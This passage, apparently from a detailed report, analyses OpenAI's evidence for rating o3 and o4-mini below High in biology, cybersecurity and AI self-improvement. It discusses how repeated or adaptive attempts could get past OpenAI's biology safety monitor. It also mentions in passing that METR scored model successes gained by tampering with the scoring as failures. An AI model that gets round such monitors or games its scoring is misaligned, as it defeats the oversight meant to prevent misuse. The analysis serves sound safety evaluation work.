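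OpenAI had published more results in February. On BioLP-Bench, a set of 800 questions about laboratory protocols, o3-mini and all later models had beaten the expert score of 38.4%. Deep research had scored 90% on 1,520 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Both results pointed towards a High rating, though the questions were public and OpenAI considered them contaminated.

The April card also lacks some evidence that favored a rating below High. In February, a group of experts reviewed the test results for deep research, used the model for a limited time, and judged that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This was the most direct evidence about novices in either card, but it is not quite conclusive, because a model that doesn't fully enable the average novice could still enable a more able one.

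### How close was "on the cusp"?

Although OpenAI judged the models to be below High, it wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It called for wider preparations, such as better physical security for materials that could be used in a weapon.

In April, OpenAI reused the wording from its deep research system card almost unchanged, even though the best ProtocolQA score had risen sharply since that card. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. OpenAI later rated its ChatGPT agent High.

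A model can be on the cusp of High and still below it, so OpenAI did not contradict itself. But the test results were only a lower bound on the models' abilities, so if the measured ability was just short of the threshold, even a small underestimate could have changed the verdict. The SAG could have asked for a deep dive in this situation, but the card doesn't describe one of the models' biology capabilities. OpenAI also didn't publish the indicative thresholds for the four tests, so readers can't see how close the scores came.

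### Can experts' scores show what a novice could do?

Comparing models with experts makes sense if a novice mainly lacks expert advice. A model that knows less than an expert cannot fully replace one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains that until recently companies could use such comparisons to help rule out risks, because models did worse than experts on biology tests. Once models do better than experts, companies can no longer use the same tests this way, but the higher scores don't prove that the models are dangerous.

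Even a model that does worse than experts might help a novice. For example, someone who could solve 5% of laboratory problems alone could benefit greatly from a model that solves 40%, whether experts solve 42% or 80%. But the novice may not notice when the model is wrong, and a single bad step can ruin weeks of work. The risk therefore depends largely on whether novices benefit from advice they cannot check.

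The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published by Jasper Götting and colleagues in the same month as the verdict, provided independent evidence of o3's knowledge of practical problems in virology laboratories. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. This result is much stronger than beating an average of 40% on SecureBio's earlier questions, because each expert was tested on a familiar field.

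The VCT is also a harder kind of test than the one OpenAI used. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a person or model taking it must find all the correct statements in a list of four to ten. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of a newer AI model, reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, which make up 107 of the 279 questions in the full test.

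Because experts scored so low, a model could outscore nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. The VCT also excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The o3 result therefore weakens the argument that the model knew too little to help, but doesn't show that a novice could use that knowledge.

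### What happened when novices used the models?

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at SecureBio, gave novices computer-based biology problems, with and without AI. Participants in the AI condition could use o3, o4-mini, and models from Anthropic and Google, while those in the control condition had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one condition for longer coding tasks. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

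Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only the internet and a short time limit, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices failed to use some of the models' knowledge.

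All this work took place on a computer. Growing cells or handling tiny volumes of liquid also takes manual skill, and a novice has to recognise when something has gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on such tasks in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

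Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The AI group could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These included o3 and o4-mini from the start and GPT-5 for the last part of the trial, all without the safety classifiers that might have blocked answers. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

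This design comes close to measuring the gain described in OpenAI's definition. The internet group roughly represents people with the tools available in 2021, and the AI group represents people who also have a model. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out a large benefit from AI. The success rate with AI was an estimated 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

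Other results suggest that AI gave some help:

- In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.
- The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- Across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
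- An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the low success rates, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were least helpful where an error was hard for a novice to spot. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may be better than text for teaching manual skills.

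Some participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since a determined attacker might learn to use a model better or build extra tools around it.

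Participants in the trial also did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. This made the work easier for both groups, and the trial could not test whether AI would have helped with those steps. The participants did not quite fit OpenAI's definition of novices. Half came from biological fields, but others had studied the humanities, and someone with more relevant training might make better use of the same advice.

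This trial is the most relevant evidence available on the April verdict, and it mostly supports OpenAI's determination. People using models of o3's generation were not noticeably more likely to finish a long piece of laboratory work. But the trial cannot rule out a gain that some would call meaningful, and it pools o3 with several other models. It also came too late to inform the SAG, so in April 2025 OpenAI had test scores near or above those of experts and had to judge without such a trial how much of the models' knowledge a novice could use.

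### Could OpenAI have tested novices before the release?

A trial on the scale of the laboratory study, known as the Active Site trial, would not have fitted into the release schedule. It cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. In a post that draws on a staff member's experience of helping to run the trial, METR estimates that companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

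Smaller trials were possible. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic, a rival developer, had tested how much its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models helped novices plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The gains in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had only about eight to ten participants, so they could give only rough estimates. Hong and colleagues cite a human study that OpenAI's researchers had also published, in January 2024, on whether AI helped people with written tasks related to biological threats.

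METR proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. A company could then release a model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next trial gave a worrying result. This would have been feasible for o3, because OpenAI kept the model's weights and could change its protections after release. Releasing a model before the next trial adds some risk, which METR considers tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the stakes are not too high.

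### What safeguards did OpenAI add anyway?

The framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding whether it has. The main addition for o3 and o4-mini was a monitor for biological and chemical risks, which uses reasoning to check conversations for danger and determine whether to block an answer. OpenAI had already used a similar monitor for image generation in GPT-4o.

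OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the training data, including content that could help someone make a weapon. It trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering harmless ones. It was developing classifiers, programs that sort prompts by risk, to help it find and act against accounts that broke its rules.

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a campaign in which red-teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help. The red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe, and in OpenAI's simulation, the monitor caught 305 of them, or 98.7%. If these conversations were a random sample of such attempts, the monitor's true miss rate would probably be between about 0.4% and 3.3%.

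In its simulation, OpenAI applied its blocking rules to conversations red-teamers had already finished, so they never had a chance to try something else after being blocked. A real user could rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or open another account. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover such adaptive attacks and said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them.

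An attacker could get past the monitor simply by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.987^50, or about 48%. An attacker who learned from each block might need fewer attempts. But dozens of blocked requests from one account should attract attention, and human monitoring could help most in such cases. OpenAI did not report how quickly its staff would notice and respond.

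The 98.7% figure also does not account for false alarms. A monitor that blocked every biology question would catch all 309 conversations but be useless to researchers. OpenAI did not state how often its monitor blocked legitimate questions, so it is hard to judge how strict the company could make it without blocking too many of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information from the models they used, despite the safeguards. This does not show that OpenAI's monitor failed, because participants used several companies' models and the test questions were about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, much of which a well-designed monitor should allow.

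OpenAI would have needed more evidence that its safeguards worked if it had judged the models High. The framework's examples of suitable evidence include red-teaming each monitoring system, measuring how quickly staff fix newly discovered jailbreaks, and checking how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. The test on 309 conversations covers only part of the first.

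## Why were the models judged below High in cybersecurity?

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks for attackers, such as the shortage of skilled hackers and the long time a serious break-in can take. OpenAI fears that attackers could then carry out far more attacks of the kinds they already know, and that defenders would fall behind.

Under the definition, a model can reach High either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make a program do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is the code or series of actions that takes advantage of it. The second route requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that only found vulnerabilities would not meet it.

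OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High for two reasons. The models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges, and they could not complete an attack on a simulated network unless OpenAI gave them code for part of the solution. The hacking challenges mainly test whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, while the simulated networks mainly test whether it can carry out a whole operation. OpenAI also found both models better at autonomous cyber operations than any model it had released before.

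### How did the models do on hacking challenges?

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, participants prove they have broken into a flawed system by producing a piece of text, the flag, that the organisers hid in it. OpenAI tested the models on more than 100 public challenges, which involved attacking websites, hijacking running programs, breaking encryption, or working out what unfamiliar programs do. A cybersecurity expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges by the skill they required. Every solution at college and professional level had to combine at least two steps, and copying a textbook example would not work.

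Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 89% of those at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. Both did much better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI attributed this to better tool use and an ability to benefit from long attempts.

It is hard to see from these numbers why o3 failed. It solved 59% of the professional-level challenges, but as with the biology tests, OpenAI did not publish its indicative threshold. OpenAI also did not say how many challenges were at that level, so readers cannot work out how much of the 59% is due to chance.

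There are still good reasons to discount the score. Someone attempting a CTF challenge knows that the system has an exploitable flaw, while a real intruder does not. The challenges were also public, so even without web access the models may have benefited from published solutions seen in training.

The measure itself is generous too. OpenAI reported pass@12 from 16 runs per challenge, and the standard way to estimate pass@k from n runs, of which c succeeded, is

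pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The figures that follow are calculations from OpenAI's run counts, not results that OpenAI published. If a model solved a challenge in one run out of 16, its pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. This is simply the chance that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include the successful one. Two successes give 95%. OpenAI described its metric as taken "over the best set of rollouts", which might mean something more generous still: if it picked the best 12 runs, a single success would count in full.

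A pass@12 of 59% can therefore result from very different success rates on a single attempt. A model could solve 59% of the challenges every time and never solve the rest, or it could have a 7% chance on every attempt at every challenge. o3's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere between 7% and 59%.

That range matters because an attacker cannot always try again unnoticed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) lists consistency as one of three skills a model needs for a High rating, since a consistent attacker can do more damage and is harder to detect. OpenAI also added a test that scores single attempts. In April 2025, none of OpenAI's own published tests measured how consistently the models succeeded without help.

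### Could the models carry out a whole attack?

OpenAI tested the models on two practice networks, which it called a cyber range. The larger one imitated the systems of a small online retailer, including a cloud store of sensitive data and a web server running a real open-source shop program. The model started with control of one computer. It had to explore the network, find an administrator's password, take over the web server and use it to reach the data. The weaknesses were all of known kinds, but the model had to work out where they were and in what order to use them.

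The smaller network had two computers. The model had to find a password left in a file, log in to the second computer and exploit a flaw there to gain full control. OpenAI admitted that this scenario was unrealistic but included it because a model that failed the retailer scenario might still manage an easier one.

OpenAI ran both scenarios under three conditions:

- The model got the goal and a key for logging in, and nothing else.
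- It also got hints, in the form of a rough plan of the attack.
- It got partial code for the solution.

Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either scenario when given only the goal or when given hints. When given the code, both models completed the retailer attack fairly reliably and the smaller scenario very reliably. Older models often struggled with the retailer attack even with the code, and some did not read it properly.

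OpenAI also recorded which milestones the models reached. On the retailer network, they made little progress unaided. The hints, which named the relevant parts of the network and their rough order, helped a great deal, but both models then got stuck because they could not find a way to run their own commands on the web server. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every milestone without help and failed only to carry out the final exploit properly. OpenAI warned that the milestones were a rough measure because it had left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect.

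These failures are strong evidence that the models could not automate whole operations. The High threshold concerns reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that cannot break into the easier practice networks is unlikely to break into those. One of the retailer's servers, for example, required no password. In the December addendum, OpenAI acknowledged that its ranges lacked the active defences and monitoring of a hardened target, as well as the clutter of a network that people have used for years.

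The retailer result also counts against the models on vulnerabilities. Even with a plan of the attack, they could not find and exploit a documented flaw in widely available software that would have let them into the web server.

But two networks are a small sample. Each also had only one intended route, so a model that lacked a single required skill would fail the whole scenario. The success with partial code is also some cause for concern, because an experienced criminal might write the hard part of an attack once and leave a model to carry it out against many victims. That would remove a bottleneck even though the model was not working alone. OpenAI's test does not show whether o3 could have done this, because the supplied code fitted the test network and real victims' systems differ.

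### How much do the failures rule out?

OpenAI ran the retailer scenario 30 times under each condition and the smaller scenario 16 times. A model that fails 30 times in a row may still succeed on the next attempt. The figures below are calculated from these run counts and, like the CTF figures above, are not OpenAI's own.

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of success on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of failing all 30 is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the failures rule out any higher success rate. But a model with a 9.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 12 attempts with probability

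1 − (1 − 0.095)^12 ≈ 0.70

So the true pass@12 could be as high as about 70% even though the reported pass@12 is zero. The smaller scenario had only 16 runs, so its upper limits are about 17% per attempt and 89% over 12 attempts.

This is the worst case consistent with the counts, and the true rates were probably much lower. OpenAI tested versions of each model with and without web access, and with and without refusals. Pooling their results would lower the upper limit. If four versions of o3 each failed 30 times, the limit would drop from 9.5% to about 2.5% per attempt, or 26% over 12 attempts. Pooling assumes that the versions were about equally able, though, and failures from a version that refused to attack would provide no information about its ability.

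The milestones are more informative than the success counts. A model that repeatedly stopped halfway through the retailer network probably had a success rate below one in ten. On the smaller network, o4-mini had only the last step left, so the same conclusion doesn't follow. A few dozen more runs there would have been an easy way to learn whether it was unable to finish or just unlucky.

### What did outside testers find?

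OpenAI also gave the models to Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular. It used its own challenges, of three kinds. Evasion challenges test whether a model can avoid detection by security systems. Network attack simulations test common methods of attack, and the remaining challenges test the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. These are the results that OpenAI published:

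| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average success rate, evasion | 51% | 51% |
| Average success rate, network attack | 29% | 25% |
| Average success rate, vulnerabilities | 29% | 34% |

Each model solved 23 of Pattern Labs' 36 challenges, whereas o3 was clearly ahead at every level in OpenAI's CTF results. The smaller, cheaper o4-mini did better on Pattern Labs' vulnerability challenges and on its medium challenges. With so few challenges, a difference of two could easily be chance, but these results give little reason to think o4-mini was the safer model.

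According to Irregular, both models planned ahead to some extent. When they had a target's source code, they sometimes built their own copy of the target, which was easier to explore. At other times they found information that would have got them further into the system but ignored it. OpenAI described a related failing, in which a model mistook a small setback for a serious one and abandoned its whole strategy. An attacker who does this will struggle with any long operation, so Irregular's observations fit what happened on OpenAI's practice networks.

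OpenAI and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) worded Pattern Labs' conclusion differently. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular wrote that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". OpenAI's version concerns help to a person, which is closer to how someone would probably have used o3 in 2025. But as far as either company reported, Pattern Labs tested the models without a human attacker, so it had to judge how much they would help one.

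The four failures on hard challenges are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all four about one time in five. The qualitative findings are more informative because they explain why the models failed.

The US and UK government institutes tested cyber abilities as well, but OpenAI did not publish those results either.

### Did OpenAI's tests understate the models?

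OpenAI called its cyber scores lower bounds, as it did elsewhere. Later results give some idea of how far the scores might have understated the models' abilities, but those results are mixed.

In July 2025, OpenAI replaced its set of CTF challenges for the system card of ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It added recent challenges and removed some that were trivial or did not test anything meaningful. Models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the new set. When retested, o3 and o4-mini did about as well as ChatGPT agent. They still had not completed either practice network unaided or with hints. The lower scores support the April determination, since they suggest that the original set overstated the models' abilities.

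GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, provides evidence in the other direction. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the security company XBOW (2025), GPT-5 performed comparably to o3 on CTF challenges and, like o3, could not complete any practice network unaided. Yet when Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions, it came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

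GPT-5 did no better than o3 on OpenAI's tests but competed well against some of the world's best teams. This is only weak evidence that the tests failed to capture much of what both models could do. A competition ranking depends on how the other entrants did, whereas OpenAI's score is the share of challenges solved, so a model can finish high in a hard contest while leaving many challenges unsolved. Also, nobody showed that o3 would have done as well as GPT-5 in the same event.

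The technical setup also had a large effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In the December addendum, OpenAI credited part of the recent progress to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI did not report testing o3 with anything similar in April. The newer models were also more capable, so it is impossible to tell how much a similar setup would have raised o3's scores.

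Even a much better score might not have changed OpenAI's decision. By December, OpenAI considered very strong results on all its cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex, the model in the addendum, completed 8 of 11 networks, including both that o3 had failed to complete. OpenAI still placed it below High because it was not consistent enough.

That reading is demanding. OpenAI had looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, by either route in the definition, and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. A model that was superb at finding exploits but poor at whole operations would fall short of High, although the framework treats the two as alternatives. OpenAI did not give this reasoning in April. If the SAG was already using it, the failures on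 the practice networks would have been enough to judge the models below High. If the SAG instead treated the two abilities as alternatives, it needed separate evidence on vulnerabilities, and the CTF scores were not very convincing evidence that o3 fell short.

### Does the Linux kernel flaw contradict the verdict?

On 22 May 2025, five weeks after the release, a security researcher reported that o3 had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes the flaw, which was in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. None of the cyber tests OpenAI published in April had asked the models to search real software for unknown flaws.

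Heelan had been checking ksmbd by hand and had already found a different flaw, which he used to test o3. Both were use-after-free flaws, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who controls what is written to that memory in the meantime may be able to take over the program.

For the first test he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code from ksmbd, covering the part that handles one kind of request and the functions it calls. He also explained how ksmbd works, told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same prompt 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs and found nothing wrong in 66, and he counted 28 false alarms (the figures add up to 102, which he does not explain). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs.

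He then ran o3 100 times on the code for all the request types together, about 12,000 lines. o3 found the known flaw only once, but one of its other reports described a similar flaw that was new to him, in the code that logs a user off. If two connections share a session, one can log off and release the user's data while the other is still using it. o3 had to reason about both connections acting at the same time to find this flaw, and Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

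o3 even corrected him on one point. He had proposed a repair for his original flaw, and o3's report made him realise that it would not work. Some of o3's earlier reports had made the same mistake, but others had noticed the problem.

Heelan's result is direct evidence about o3's ability to discover vulnerabilities, and it is more realistic than any CTF score. He used no scaffold or tools, only the version of o3 that any developer could buy. He wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated system, so he chose the code by rules that such a system could follow. His part in the search was therefore smaller than it might appear.

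Heelan still did much of the work. He picked the program, decided which type of flaw to look for and wrote the background material. Above all, he had to separate the true reports from the false ones, and he put the ratio at about one to fifty. In a CTF challenge, the flag confirms a success immediately, so it makes sense to count the best of 12 attempts. Nothing comparable confirms a report about the Linux kernel. With an 8% chance per run, 12 runs would find the known flaw about 63% of the time, but someone would have to read all the reports to learn which one was right. This would save an expert time, and Heelan expected the ratio to improve, but most of the effort would shift from finding flaws to checking reports, which would remain a bottleneck.

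The definition also requires the model to exploit what it finds. o3 wrote in its report that an attacker could use the flaw to run code inside the kernel, but Heelan did not describe a working exploit, by o3 or by himself. Turning a flaw that depends on exact timing into a reliable attack can be harder than finding it. His result therefore shows that o3 could do part of the discovery, but not that it automated "the discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities.

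Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "automating". Heelan thought o3 could make expert researchers "significantly more efficient and effective", though he did not think it would replace them. Attackers need much the same skills as he does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned about such help to human hackers, and under version 1 that help might have earned o3 a Medium rating. OpenAI published no test of how much faster or better a human attacker became with o3. On the available evidence, o3 was probably below High, but the case for this is weaker for vulnerabilities than for whole operations.

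OpenAI's later descriptions of the threshold do not clarify where it lies. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI described High as the ability either to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. Developing such exploits is further beyond what Heelan saw than the ability described in the framework. But meaningful assistance sounds easier to achieve than automation, and a model could provide it with a human in charge throughout.

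### What protections did the models have?

For cybersecurity, OpenAI said it monitored for high-risk threats and worked to find and disrupt the most important adversaries, including by sharing intelligence. It described no blocking monitor like the one it had added for biology, and it gave no figures on how well these cybersecurity measures worked.

Blocking is also harder to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders look for flaws the same way attackers do, and a strict filter would probably have stopped Heelan, whose work led to a kernel fix. To address this, OpenAI later planned to give vetted defenders more access than other users. It did not introduce safeguards for High cyber capability in a general-purpose model until March 2026, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

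## Why were the models judged below High in AI self-improvement?

A model reaches High in this category when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI regards this as an early sign that AI may be starting to speed up its own development. It wants its safety and security investments to be well advanced by then because, at the Critical level, new risks could emerge faster than its staff could find them.

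The High threshold is defined by a model's effect on an organisation. To determine whether o3 had reached it, OpenAI would have needed to measure how much more its researchers achieved with o3 than in 2024, and estimate how much more they would have achieved with human assistants. The system card gives neither figure. OpenAI instead ran five sets of tests and inferred from the scores that the models lacked the abilities needed to have such an effect.

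A model's scores can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. A model that fails at long projects might still save every researcher an hour a day by fixing bugs, while one that writes excellent code might change little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The effect also depends on how well people have learned to use the model, so it can grow after release even if the model stays the same.

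### What did the five tests find?

| Test | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Interview questions | Answer 97 multiple-choice and 18 coding questions based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers | Multiple choice: similar to every model since o1. Coding: near-perfect |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software faults (477 tasks) | Best score 71%, from the helpful-only o3 |
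| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce code changes that OpenAI's staff had made | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance software jobs worth $500,800 in total | All models well below the total; o4-mini's launch candidate at most $70,625 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch | o4-mini 24%, o1 23%, o3 18% |

The interview questions were too easy to be informative. OpenAI considered the coding set saturated and noted that such questions take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. On SWE-bench Verified, every version of o3 and o4-mini outscored every model OpenAI had previously launched, and the top score was ten points above o3-mini's in January.

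A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. For this test, OpenAI restored its code to how it was before an employee's change, gave the model a written description of what to do, and ran hidden tests on the result. This test is the closest of the five to the daily work of the assistant described in the threshold. Part of the rise from o3-mini's 0% in January probably comes from better tool use rather than better engineering.

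SWE-Lancer prices each job at what a freelancer earned for it. In some jobs the model writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposed solutions. o4-mini earned $56,375 for writing code but no more than $14,250 as a manager, often because it had misidentified the cause of the bug. Both new models earned less than the older o1, which made $137,125, on the manager jobs, the half of the test that depends most on judgement.

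PaperBench uses papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The model has to understand each paper's contribution, write the code and run the experiments. A rubric splits the work into 8,316 parts that OpenAI can grade separately, so o4-mini's score of 24% reflects partial credit across the papers, not full reproduction of a quarter of them.

### How did OpenAI get from the scores to the verdict?

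According to OpenAI, the SWE-bench results showed that the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, but such tasks are much simpler than the work of "a competent autonomous research assistant". The models did poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests, so they seemed to OpenAI to lack the abilities that a High rating requires.

The division between the two kinds of test is less clean than this suggests. The pull-request test is realistic, but it isn't very open-ended, since the model gets a description of the change. Nor is 44% obviously a poor score. Suppose that a change takes an engineer T hours by hand, and that instructing the model and checking its work takes c hours. If the model succeeds 44% of the time and the engineer redoes the failures, the average time is

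c + (1 − 0.44) × T

This is less than T when c is below 0.44T. If instructing the model and checking its work took a tenth of the time needed to do the job by hand, the engineer would save about a third of that time. The real saving could be much smaller, because an engineer has no hidden tests to show which changes work, and an undetected mistake may waste more time than the model saved.

OpenAI also compared the models with an *autonomous* assistant, while the threshold only requires an equal effect. Many small savings could in principle add up to one assistant's worth of help, even if the model could not do an assistant's job. How far they could add up depends on how researchers spend their time. If a model can help with a share f of a researcher's work, and makes that share s times as fast, the researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of

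1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 40% and s at 4, the factor is about 1.43. Even if the model did its share instantly, the factor could not exceed 1.67. An assistant who added half as much output as the researcher would raise the pair's output by a factor of 1.5. A model that helped only with well-specified coding could match that only if such coding took up at least a third of researchers' time. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why OpenAI's distinction matters. Weakness at open-ended work limits the total effect, however good the model is at the rest. The size of the effect also depends on what share of researchers' work was well specified, which OpenAI did not report.

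o3 scored lowest of the three models on PaperBench, although it was the most capable on most other tests. The test used only 20 papers, so the gap of five or six points might be due to chance. Otherwise, either o3 was worse at reproducing research than the model it replaced, or the test setup failed to bring out what it could do. OpenAI did not explain the result or give a score for human researchers for comparison.

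None of this makes a High rating likely. A model that fails at more than half of OpenAI engineers' ordinary code changes, even when given a description of each, is far from a very capable engineer. The objection is that OpenAI showed the models to be bad substitutes for an assistant and left readers to assume that their total effect was also smaller than an assistant's.

### What is a time horizon?

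The main outside evidence came from METR, which tested earlier checkpoints of both models in the weeks before release. It measures how long a task can be before a model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task.
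2. The model tries each task several times, using a scaffold.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length in human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which on a logarithmic scale of task length can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 90 minutes would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

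By this measure, o3's horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes and o4-mini's about 1 hour 15 minutes. METR counted any success a model got by tampering with the scoring as a failure. Both horizons were longer than those of other public models and longer than METR had projected from the earlier trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months before, had a horizon of 56 minutes. At the old rate, two months of progress would have raised that to about 68 minutes.

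The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for o3 of 48 to 165 minutes. METR (2026) later re-estimated o3's horizon with a larger set of tasks and different software, and got 121 minutes, with an interval of 74 to 201. The software also affected the results on the original tasks, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's own software and 78 with its replacement, and its scores were significantly lower with the replacement. The figure in the system card was therefore probably somewhat low, but not by enough to change what it implies for the verdict.

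A horizon of 90 minutes doesn't mean that o3 could do any 90-minute piece of an OpenAI researcher's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can score, and the human times come from people who started without knowing the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An established employee would finish the same tasks sooner, and most of their own work is messier. METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

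The horizon is consistent with OpenAI's determination, since a mid-career engineer handles projects that take weeks. But like OpenAI's own tests, it measures what a model can finish alone.

### Why did o3 do badly on RE-Bench?

Some readers thought METR's results for o3 conflicted, because o3 had the longest time horizon but a lower average than some other models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. RE-Bench is arguably more relevant to self-improvement than the time horizon is, since its problems resemble AI research more closely than most of METR's tasks do. One reader asked whether the low average meant that the trend towards longer tasks was about to break down.

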